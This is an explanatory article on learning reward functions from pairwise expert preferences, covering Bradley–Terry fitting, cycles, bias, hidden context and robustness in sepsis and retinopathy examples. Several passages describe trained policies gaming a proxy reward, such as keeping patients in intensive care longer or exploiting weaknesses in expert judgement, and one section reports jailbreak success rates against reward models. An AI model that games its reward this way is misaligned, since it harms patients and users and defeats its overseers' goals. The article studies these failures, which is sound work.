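# Learning reward functions from expert pairwise preferences: inconsistency, bias and proxy risk

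## Learning a goal from expert comparisons

Preference-based reward learning gives a computer program a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Experts look at two options at a time and say which is better. A statistical model turns their answers into a score, and the program learns to act in ways that score highly. The best-known use is training chat assistants. Medicine is a harder case because experts disagree, outcomes arrive late and mistakes harm people.

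In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it by repeatedly adjusting fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) over several days. A program that advises on these doses needs a measure of success. Survival is the obvious one, but it is known only at the end, after many separate decisions, and it counts a patient who walks home within a week the same as one who leaves after a month with failed kidneys. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes two hand-made alternatives. One combines SOFA, a score of organ failure, with the level of lactate in the blood. The other uses NEWS2, an early-warning score computed from vital signs. Both give feedback at every step of treatment, but Tan and colleagues argue that such formulas still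 miss much of the patient's recovery and of the burden of treatment.

A doctor who reads the records of two patients can often say which course went better, but not by how many points. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019) make the general point in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that in some real problems nobody can supply a numerical reward, while a judgement of "better" or "higher" is easy to get.

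An expert is someone whose training and experience make their judgement the best evidence available, in this case the doctor. A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two options is better, without a score for either. The true goal is what the designers actually want, whether or not anyone can measure it; for sepsis it is something like good care. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the true goal, such as survival or SOFA. A reward model is also a proxy: it is a function fitted to pairwise preferences that gives each option a numerical score. A policy is the rule or model that chooses actions or produces answers, and designers train it to score well. In medicine the options being compared are usually trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as one patient's stay in intensive care. Tan and colleagues divide each stay into four-hour steps, where the state is a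 list of the patient's measurements and the action is a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor.

### From pairs to a policy

The method has five steps: choose pairs, collect judgements, fit scores, optimise a policy and check the result. Most current versions descend from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without showing them the true score. Earlier studies had already combined preferences with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), but Christiano and colleagues did so on a larger scale. Yu and colleagues list several earlier studies that applied the combination to chemotherapy, using a mathematical model of tumour growth instead of real patients.

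Their program chose which pairs of video clips to show people. It fitted three reward models, each to a different random sample of the answers so far, and selected the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random. The clips also began from different situations, which makes a comparison harder to interpret. This problem is worse when doctors compare two hospital stays, because the sicker patient may have had better care and still done worse.

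Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to answer that the left was better, the right was better, the two were equal, or they couldn't tell. The program discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. The contractors were not experts and had only a sentence or two describing the task. Judgements about a three-day course of treatment may take more time and effort to collect.

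Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons between clips much more easily than consistent scores for each clip. They also tested the two forms of feedback with a computer in place of the human judge. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither form was consistently better on the games.

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) gave a method for turning pairwise judgements into scores. An observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone supposed that the perceived quality of each specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and he calculated the distance between two specimens from the share of judgements that favoured one of them. A split of 99 to 1 implies a much larger distance than a split of 55 to 45.

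The version in common use today is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Early applications, as Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, recalled, came mostly from food technology, marketing research and sport. Each option has a hidden score $r$, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

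$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Thurstone used the normal curve where Bradley and Terry used the logistic one, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data almost equally well.

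For a trajectory, the reward model scores each step from its state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, and the trajectory's score is the sum:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose one stay has step scores of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9, and another has 0.1, 0.0 and −0.4. The totals are 0.6 and −0.3, the gap is 0.9, and the model predicts that experts will prefer the first stay in 71% of judgements. The experts compare whole stays rather than scoring individual steps, and the fitting procedure finds the step scores that best explain many such judgements. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a plain sum also assumes that the judge doesn't care when in the trajectory good and bad things happen.

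Fitting means choosing the reward model, nowadays usually a neural network, that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. Equivalently, it minimises the negative log-likelihood, where $w$ is the option the expert preferred and $l$ the one the expert rejected:

$$L = -\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(w) - r(l)\big)$$

A judgement adds 0.20 to the loss if the model gave the expert's answer a probability of 82%, and 1.71 if it gave that answer only 18%. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss, so they change the scores most.

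Once there is a score for every step, the remaining problem looks like ordinary reinforcement learning, and the policy trains to collect as much score as it can. Designers of language models usually add a brake. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the policy it started from, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The brake is there because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of options that the experts compared. Push too far past them and gains on the proxy can lower the true goal, which is overoptimisation.

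The steps normally repeat for the same reason. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the method as a cycle in which the improved policy produces new trajectories, the judges compare them, and the reward model is trained again. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead. On the game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. In a hospital, nobody may try out new doses to see what happens, so a treatment policy has to come from offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded decisions. The new policy then produces no trajectories for experts to compare, so the repeated comparisons that fixed the problem on Pong aren't possible.

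Checking the result is easy only when somebody knows the true goal. Christiano and colleagues knew the real reward in their eight robot tasks, so they could report that policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained on that reward. When the real reward is unknown, developers often check how well the reward model predicts new judgements. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on learning from human feedback, calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and a model can indeed predict experts' judgements well and still produce a poor policy.

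### Skipping the separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that language-model developers can merge the fitting of scores and the optimising of the policy. For the objective with the KL brake there is an exact formula for the best policy: multiply the starting policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale. Turning the formula round gives the score in terms of the policy,

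$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \text{a term that depends only on the question}$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same question, so the last term cancels. Substituting the remaining terms into the loss above gives a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model. Training then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training as the gains. The reward model is still implicit in the policy's probabilities and rests on the same assumption about how experts choose, so flaws in the preferences still affect the policy.

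### Three options and one score each

That assumption has testable consequences, and three options are enough to see them. Suppose experts prefer treatment course A to course B in 73% of judgements, and B to C in 62%. The score gaps are

$$\log\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.5$$

so A must lie about 1.5 above C, and the model predicts that experts prefer A to C in about 82% of judgements. One can get there through odds as well. Odds of 2.7 to 1 times odds of 1.6 to 1 give 4.4 to 1, which is again 82%. Hamilton and colleagues list this multiplication rule, the transitivity of odds, among the assumptions from which the whole Bradley–Terry model follows.

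Suppose the experts prefer A to C in only 55% of judgements. With a hundred independent judgements on each pair, chance could move the observed figure by about four percentage points and the prediction by about five, which can't plausibly explain a shortfall of 27 points. A different curve wouldn't help either. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a property that the Bradley–Terry model shares with Thurstone's and many others: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. Here that means at least 73%, so a figure of 55% rules out a single score per option.

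A computer will still fit scores to these judgements. With equal numbers of judgements on each pair, the best compromise predicts 63% for A over B, 52% for B over C and 65% for A over C. Each prediction is ten percentage points off, and more judgements in the same proportions would make the fitted scores more certain without reducing the error. With three options, two score gaps have to explain three percentages, which leaves one spare number to test the model. With ten options, nine gaps have to explain 45 percentages, so a bad fit is much easier to detect if someone checks for it.

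### Four kinds of error

A figure like 55% is not enough to identify its cause. At least four things can go wrong with expert comparisons, and more data affects them very differently.

Random error, which was Thurstone's starting point, occurs when the same expert sees the same pair twice and answers differently, with no systematic lean either way. Collecting four times as many judgements halves the resulting uncertainty. However, the method also depends on some of this inconsistency. If every expert always preferred A to B, and no other comparison linked the two, the loss would keep falling as the gap between their scores grew, and no finite gap would fit best. Some mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, don't depend on how close the options are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so their model never gives any answer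 a probability above 95%.

Disagreement between experts can look the same in the data as inconsistency within each expert. A 60–40 split may mean that every expert wavers, or that 60% of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. When Thurstone extended his method from one judge to a group, he called his assumption safe only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features. The figures of 73%, 62% and 55% could come from experts who never contradict themselves, if 55% of them rank the courses A > B > C, 20% rank them C > B > A, 18% C > A > B, and 7% B > C > A. Collecting more judgements gives a more exact measure of such a split, and recording which expert made each one can help to untangle it, but neither settles whose ranking the policy should follow.

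In a cycle, an expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This might happen if a doctor focuses on survival in one pair, kidney function in the next and time on a ventilator in the last. A group can also produce a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. If three experts rank the treatments A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences. More data can show whether an apparent cycle was only chance. If it was not, the remedy is to use a different model or ask the experts a different question.

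Random error, disagreement and cycles are all forms of inconsistency. Bias is an error that points the same way across many judgements, and it is the most troublesome of the four because it can occur without any inconsistency. Suppose course B has the most thorough notes, and these make every expert see it as half a point better than it is. The gap between A and B shrinks from 1.0 to 0.5, and the gap between B and C grows from 0.5 to 1.0. Experts now prefer A to B in 62% of judgements and B to C in 73%, and still prefer A to C in 82%. The odds multiply correctly and the model fits perfectly. A million more judgements would give a very precise score for B that is still half a point too high. Lambert warns that subtle biases pass straight from preference data into the trained model. Better statistics on the same answers can't stop them, because biased answers can be consistent. Finding the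 bias takes information from outside those answers, such as judgements of the same course with shorter notes, or what later happened to the patients.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of study shows how much these errors matter in practice. Mathematical results show what follows from stated assumptions, including what no number of comparisons could reveal, but not how closely real doctors meet those assumptions. Studies in which experts judge the same cases twice, or judge the same cases as their colleagues, measure inconsistency directly, often as kappa, an agreement score where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. These studies rarely go on to train a policy, so the resulting harm to a trained policy remains a guess.

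Simulations fill part of that gap. Researchers who define the true goal themselves can measure exactly how far a policy falls short of it by optimizing a learned reward, but equations usually stand in for the patients, and a formula with added noise often stands in for the experts. Patient records contain real patients and decisions, but nobody gave the doses that the new policy recommends. Tan and colleagues could therefore only test whether patients did better when their doctors happened to act more as the policy would have, and they state that this is an association, not proof of cause.

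Blinded ratings, in which clinicians compare answers without knowing who or what wrote them, remove one source of bias and show what experts prefer. But a policy that learned in training to exploit a weakness in expert judgement will also score well on these ratings, because they depend on the same judgement. Failures seen in practice are the most direct evidence that a proxy and a true goal can diverge outside the laboratory. They can't show how often this happens, because people report only the failures they notice.

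## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about a goal

If experts compared every pair of treatment courses a million times without tiring or changing their standards, their answers would form a table showing the percentage of times they preferred one course to the other in each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call this table the conditional preference distribution. If nobody records which expert gave which answer, the table is all that comparisons can provide. It contains no scores, no credit for individual steps and no measure of how much patients benefit. Designers infer these from the table, and each inference requires an assumption about how experts choose.

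### What a perfect fit leaves open

Only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores matter, so even a perfect fit has no zero point. A gap of 1.0 may separate an excellent course from a good one, or a harmful course from a disastrous one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the lack of a zero point as a reason developers struggle to set a threshold for an acceptable answer. If experts only compare patients of similar severity, the scores for mild cases and for severe cases each contain a separate unknown constant, so scores cannot be meaningfully compared between the two groups.

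The scores measure agreement rather than benefit. If a hospital replaced hurried readers with careful ones and agreement on a pair rose from 73% to 88%, the gap between the two scores would double from 1 to 2, even though the two patients' outcomes were unchanged.

Comparisons of whole trajectories leave the reward even less determined, because experts judge only the total. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every four-hour step adds 1.8 to each three-day stay, so a comparison between two such stays comes out the same. But a five-day stay gains 3.0, so a policy trained on the shifted reward scores better by keeping patients in intensive care longer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) calls this constant shift an identifiability problem, meaning that even perfect data may not resolve it, and notes that some kinds of pairs reduce it. Comparing stays of different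 lengths should help if experts really do add up the rewards for each step.

Preferences between whole stays also don't determine how much each step contributed to the total score. Suppose every recorded patient who received a large dose of fluid on the first day also received a vasopressor on the second, and the experts' preferences imply a total score 1.0 higher for these stays. Scores of 1.0 for the fluid and 0 for the vasopressor would fit these preferences, but so would 0 and 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3.0 and −2.0. Only stays with one treatment but not the other can distinguish between these possibilities. A policy trained on the last pair of scores would give the fluid and withhold the vasopressor, for a predicted total of 3.0, although no expert has judged such a stay.

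### When one score per option is the wrong model

Pukdee and colleagues work out when a table of preferences fits the Bradley–Terry model. One sufficient condition is that the preferred and rejected options in each record come independently from two separate pools. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the preferred pool to its share of the rejected pool. For example, an option that makes up 30% of the preferred pool and 10% of the rejected pool scores log 3, or about 1.1. Conversely, any table that fits the model could have come from two such pools. The condition can fail badly when somebody produces the preferred option by editing the rejected one, as a senior doctor might when correcting a junior's treatment plan.

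If the table does not fit, training still settles on an answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual loss splits into a constant and a weighted sum:

$$L(r) = \text{constant} + \sum_{\{i,j\}} n_{ij}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the true share of judgements that favour option $i$ over option $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data. The KL divergence measures the difference between the true split of answers and the predicted one. With enough data, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the experts' preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears.

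The choice of pairs can therefore change the ranking. The experts in the earlier example preferred A to B in 73% of judgements, B to C in 62% and A to C in 55%. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit puts B slightly above C. If the data contain ten times as many comparisons of A with C as of either other pair, the best fit predicts 59% for A over B, 48% for B over C and 56% for A over C. C now ranks above B, although the experts still prefer B to C in 62% of judgements.

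Collecting equal numbers of comparisons doesn't guarantee that a wrong model's scores are interpretable when experts report only which option is better. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, note that equal numbers do make the scores interpretable when the answers are graded, such as "better by three points".

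Pukdee and colleagues checked their result on artificial judgements from two sources built to have the same best-fitting scores. Only one source followed the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of judgements rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target for both sources. The average error in the predicted percentages fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points for the source that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the other. Most of that 6.6-point error comes from the Bradley–Terry model itself.

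The options that the comparisons cover also matter, even when the model is right. Pukdee and colleagues show that accuracy depends on the size of the score gaps and on how well the recorded comparisons link the options the model will later rank. They fitted reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets and tested them all on general instruction-following. Two data sets that concentrate on safety gave 74% and 75% accuracy. A set with smaller score gaps but better links to the test gave 78%, and comparisons from the same source as the test gave 82%. The correct answers for this test came from another reward model, so the figures don't measure agreement with people. Still, a hospital that collected comparisons of mild cases would have good reason to distrust the scores for severe ones.

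### A cycle fits as a three-way tie

Three clinicians who rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B split 2:1 on every pair, as before. Matching a 2:1 split requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so A should be 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. No set of rewards can satisfy all three, because together they would put A 2.08 above itself.

The best fit is three equal scores. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, where the true figure is 67%, and its average loss is 0.693 per judgement. Predicting the true percentages would lower the loss to 0.637. Anyone who looked only at the scores would think the clinicians had no preference, although each has a strict ranking.

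Uneven sampling can also easily break a tie like this. If the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B third. Two of the three clinicians prefer C to A, but the policy will recommend A because the clinicians happened to be asked to compare A with B more often. How often real experts produce cycles is an empirical question.

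### Majorities with weak preferences

Suppose 60% of experts see treatment A as better by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% see treatment B as better by 10 units. The mean advantage of A is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$$

so on average B is much better. If every expert simply picks the treatment that he or she thinks is better, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The fit puts A above B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the policy recommends A.

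Inconsistent answers can reveal some of the strength of a preference. If experts answered as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, those who prefer A by a gap of 1 would choose it only 73% of the time, and the others would almost never choose it. A would then win 44% of the comparisons, and the fit would favour B. But the probability of choosing an option can't exceed 100%, so a benefit of 10 affects the result hardly more than a benefit of 5.

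*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input. Here, the expert's identity is hidden context, and so is a doctor's criterion if it changes from one comparison to the next. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves most users a little time but deprives poorer users of information they badly need.

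They prove that under hidden context the fit ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, a small penalty on large scores, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. In the cycle above, every treatment has a Borda count of 50%, so they tie.

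A Borda count can even put one treatment first when a majority of experts prefers another. Suppose 41% of experts rank the treatments A-B-C, 10% rank them A-C-B and 49% rank them B-C-A. A beats each of the other two in 51% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 51%. B beats A in 49% and C in 90%, which averages to about 70%, so the fit ranks B first. If C, which no expert ranks first, had not been in the data, the fit would have ranked A first and the policy would have recommended A instead of B.

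Experts who understand this have a reason to lie. If the 41% claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 49% and their favourite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda rule.

The fit ranks options by their mean benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently, which is close to what Thurstone assumed. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the 60–40 split, for example, if the 40% saw B as better by half a unit instead of 10, the mean would favour A by 0.4, but every expert would give the same answers as before.

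Mean benefit may not be the right goal either. Taking a mean assumes that one expert's unit of benefit is worth the same as another's, which we cannot check from comparisons. It also gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A doctor who sees a tenfold benefit may have noticed something the others missed, or may just be wrong.

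Researchers also looked for hidden context in a public set of chatbot comparisons, where raters judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A model fitted to the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of these prompts, compared with 52% for a model fitted to the helpfulness judgements. The rate was 25% for a model fitted to both sets of judgements without information about which question the rater had answered. An assistant trained with these reward models might behave somewhat differently.

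### A gamble that wins 70% of comparisons

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, give a robotics example in which experts make no mistakes and agree with each other, but their comparisons still produce the wrong ranking. One robot policy scores 1 on a task with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 0.7. A steadier policy scores 0.8 or 0.9 equally often, for a mean of 0.85. When single attempts are compared, the erratic policy wins 70% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks it higher despite its lower mean, and more data only makes that ranking more certain.

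In a medical example, one drug completely cures 70% of patients and kills the rest, while another reliably produces a good but incomplete recovery. Experts who compare one patient from each group will prefer the first drug's outcome in 70% of pairs, and each of those judgments will be correct.

Scoring finished hospital stays instead of drugs lets the designers average the scores over all the patients who took each drug, but the averages are reliable only if the gaps between the scores are right. If experts always prefer a cure to a partial recovery, and a partial recovery to death, their choices reveal the order of the three outcomes but not how far apart they are. With equal numbers of each comparison and a penalty on large scores, the fitted score for partial recovery is exactly halfway between the other two. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for a cure, the steady drug then scores 0.5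 and the gamble scores 0.7. Experts could weigh the risk properly if they saw the full range of results for each drug, but somebody would have to know those results first.

Badithela and colleagues recommend comparing measured averages wherever a measure exists and regard Bradley–Terry scores as most useful where none exists. In real robot trials, all four versions of the model they tried ranked seven policies differently when the number of evaluations rose from 2,450 to 5,106. Several of those policies performed almost equally well, so the instability is probably due more to small differences in performance than to gambles.

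### Good decisions that end badly

So far the experts have compared what happened to patients. They might instead compare how well the doctors acted. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, set these two possibilities against each other. In the partial return model, people compare the sums of rewards, as in most work since Christiano and colleagues. In the regret model, they compare how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

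$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the expected total reward from state $s_t$ if every decision from then on is optimal. $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and making optimal decisions afterwards.

Suppose a gravely ill patient has a 30% chance of survival with the best care, receives it and dies. Another patient has a 95% chance, receives a poorly chosen drug that lowers it to 75%, and survives. If survival is worth 1, the reward sums are 0 and 1, and the partial return model predicts that experts will prefer the second stay in 73% of judgements. The regrets are 0 and 0.20, so the regret model predicts that they will prefer the first stay in 55%. A policy trained on the sums could learn to prescribe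 the poorly chosen drug, because the patient who received it lived.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a deterministic example. Two stretches of behaviour each have a total reward of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each equally often. One has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts a preference for the other, which most people probably would choose.

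In tests with human judges, Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described people's preferences better than the partial return model and led to better reward functions. The judges compared movements in a simple grid world, and Knox and colleagues call for further tests, including with deep learning. In theory, the regret model can also identify a reward function in cases where the partial return model can't. But computing regret requires knowing how a patient would have fared under the best possible care, which nobody knows for sepsis.

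Designers who choose the wrong one of these two models can still get a good policy. If experts judge by regret but the designers fit a model that assumes they compare sums of reward, the learned score for each step amounts to the optimal advantage, $Q^* - V^*$, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests that this may be why such fits still work well. Picking the highest-scoring action in each state is then optimal. But the scores no longer measure how patients fare, because perfect care scores zero whether the patient is dying or mildly ill. They also depend on which treatments were available, so a new drug could make them out of date.

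An easier measure is to tell experts whether to judge which patient did better or which patient received better care, given what the doctors knew. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests ways, including training, to bring people's answers closer to a chosen preference model. Instructions may not be enough in medicine, since people who know how a case ended tend to judge the decisions by the outcome, an error known as outcome bias.

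### Repairs and their costs

When experts disagree, designers can record who gave each answer and fit a separate model to each group, such as surgeons and intensive-care doctors. Each model then has fewer judgements to learn from, and someone still has to decide how much weight each group gets. When experts change criteria between comparisons, designers can ask about survival and kidney function separately. This requires more questions and a rule for combining the answers, such as a strict order of priority (a lexicographic reward).

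If nobody recorded the groups, researchers can try to infer them with a mixture model. In this model, the chance of preferring A to B is a weighted average over several hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. Fang and colleagues warn that such mixtures are very difficult to analyse.

Sometimes the groups cannot be inferred. If half the experts rank the treatments A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common, so no number of anonymous pairwise answers can tell the two populations apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a general result, which it credits to Qin and colleagues: when raters differ in unrecorded ways and provide only a finite number of pairwise preferences, the mix of rater types is not identifiable, and identifying it requires rankings of three or more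 options. Full rankings would distinguish the populations in the example, because nobody in the first ranks B first, while a third of the experts in the second do. Asking each expert about all three pairs and keeping that expert's answers together would also work here, since the three answers amount to a ranking.

The usual model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry. The probability that the expert picks an option first is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the option's score, and the expert then picks from the remaining options in the same way. With scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, the ranking A-B-C has a probability of 63% × 62%, or 39%. An expert ranking three hospital stays has to keep all three in mind instead of two. The model assumes that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of choosing the other two, and Fang and colleagues note that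 critics find this too restrictive. Rankings also conceal cycles in the expert's preferences, because a ranking cannot contain one.

Another repair gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single score, with a wider distribution for treatments on which experts disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this to detect the mixed criteria in the chatbot data. In one version of their method, the options explained 53% of the variation in scores with both kinds of judgement, compared with 89% for helpfulness judgements alone and 77% for harmlessness judgements alone. They then ranked answers by the low end of each distribution instead of the middle. In the better of their two versions, this reduced the share of jailbreaks that succeeded against the reward model from 25% with the ordinary model to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without this cautious rule,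 both versions did worse than the ordinary model, at 31% and 32%. In medicine, the rule could count against any treatment that doctors disagree about, including a good new one.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also uses distributions, which can have several peaks, and shows that Bradley–Terry is the special case where every option's distribution has the same fixed shape. It adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to anchor the scores to an absolute scale, which means more work for the raters. The labels changed average benchmark results by a point or less, but those benchmarks mostly test whether a model ranks answers correctly, which the anchors aren't meant to improve.

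Learning a distribution over rewards still can't recover the mean benefit from comparisons alone, because that requires information about the size of the benefits. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical ratings does recover the mean, even with hidden context, but designers turned to comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent ratings.

Okahara and colleagues split the log odds of each pair into a part that comes from a hierarchy and a part that comes from cycles. The preferences of 73% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 55% for A over C correspond to log odds of 1.00 for A over B, 0.49 for B over C and −0.20 for C over A. In a consistent hierarchy these would add up to zero. They add up to 1.28, so the cyclic part of each pair is a third of that, or 0.43. Subtracting it leaves a hierarchy with A 0.57 above B and B 0.06 above C. For the three clinicians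 with rotated rankings, each pair has log odds of 0.69, all of it cyclic, and there is no hierarchy.

With ten options, the model needs 36 parameters to describe cycles, in addition to the nine score gaps. Okahara and colleagues shrink the cyclic part towards zero unless the data clearly support it. They tested the model on simulations and on records of dominance among animals, not on expert judgements. The cyclic part also gives a policy no quantity to maximise. They offer a ranking in blocks and a map of the pairwise preferences that the data support, instead of a full ranking.

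Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores. Raheja and Pochhi attribute it to Munos and colleagues, who treat the choice of a policy as a game between two players. The aim is a policy whose choices experts prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. For the three clinicians, the solution is to pick A, B or C at random with equal probability. Any fixed choice would lose 2:1 to one of its rivals, while the random mixture wins exactly half its comparisons against each option. In a hospital, this would mean assigning treatment by lottery to patients with the same condition. Where one option beats every other, the method always chooses it, however narrow the majority. It therefore recommends A in the 60–40 example and, in the two-drug example, the drug that kills 30% of patients.

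## How consistently experts judge

Some of the best evidence for asking experts to compare cases comes from eye doctors who examine premature babies. In retinopathy of prematurity, abnormal blood vessels grow in the retina and can cause blindness. Doctors look for "plus disease", in which the vessels at the back of the eye become wide and twisted, because whether they treat the baby often depends on it. They classify each eye as normal, pre-plus or plus.

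Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, asked six experts, each with at least ten years' experience, to judge 34 retinal photographs in two ways. When the experts assigned categories, their weighted kappa averaged 0.27 and was only 0.06 for one pair of experts. The weighting treats a disagreement between normal and plus as worse than one between normal and pre-plus. The experts also compared photographs in pairs and said which showed worse disease. The severity rankings built from these comparisons had an average correlation of 0.84 between experts and a lowest correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match.

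### Same order, different cut-points

In a companion paper with the same main title, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016) traced the disagreement to the borders between categories. They had eight experts classify photographs, then arranged the photographs by average rating. Each expert was consistently strict or lenient. The experts shared a scale of severity but set different cut-points, the levels at which pre-plus and plus disease begin.

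Different cut-points alone can make kappa low. Suppose two doctors rank ten photographs in the same order of severity, but one diagnoses disease in the worst seven and the other only in the worst three. They give the same diagnosis for 60% of the photographs, and chance would give 42%, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or 0.31. If they were asked which photograph in each pair showed more severe disease, they would agree on all 45 possible pairs.

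Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues turned the paired answers into rankings with the Elo method, which comes from chess. Every photograph starts with the same rating, and each comparison moves points from the loser to the winner:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

$S$ is 1 if the expert picks A and 0 otherwise, $E$ is the probability of that pick based on the current ratings, and $K$ sets the step size. With $K = 32$, a common choice in chess, a photograph gains 16 points for beating one with the same rating and 24 for beating one rated 200 points higher. The formula for $E$ is the Bradley–Terry curve in different units, and each update is a small step towards a better Bradley–Terry fit. An Elo ranking therefore can't show a cycle, and it reduces the effect of isolated slips because each photograph can be compared with 33 others.

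The 0.84 correlation therefore doesn't measure how often two experts agree on a single pair. If severity scores follow a bell curve, two rankings with that correlation still put about 18% of pairs in opposite orders. The experts' raw answers probably conflict more often, since the ratings average out some of the slips.

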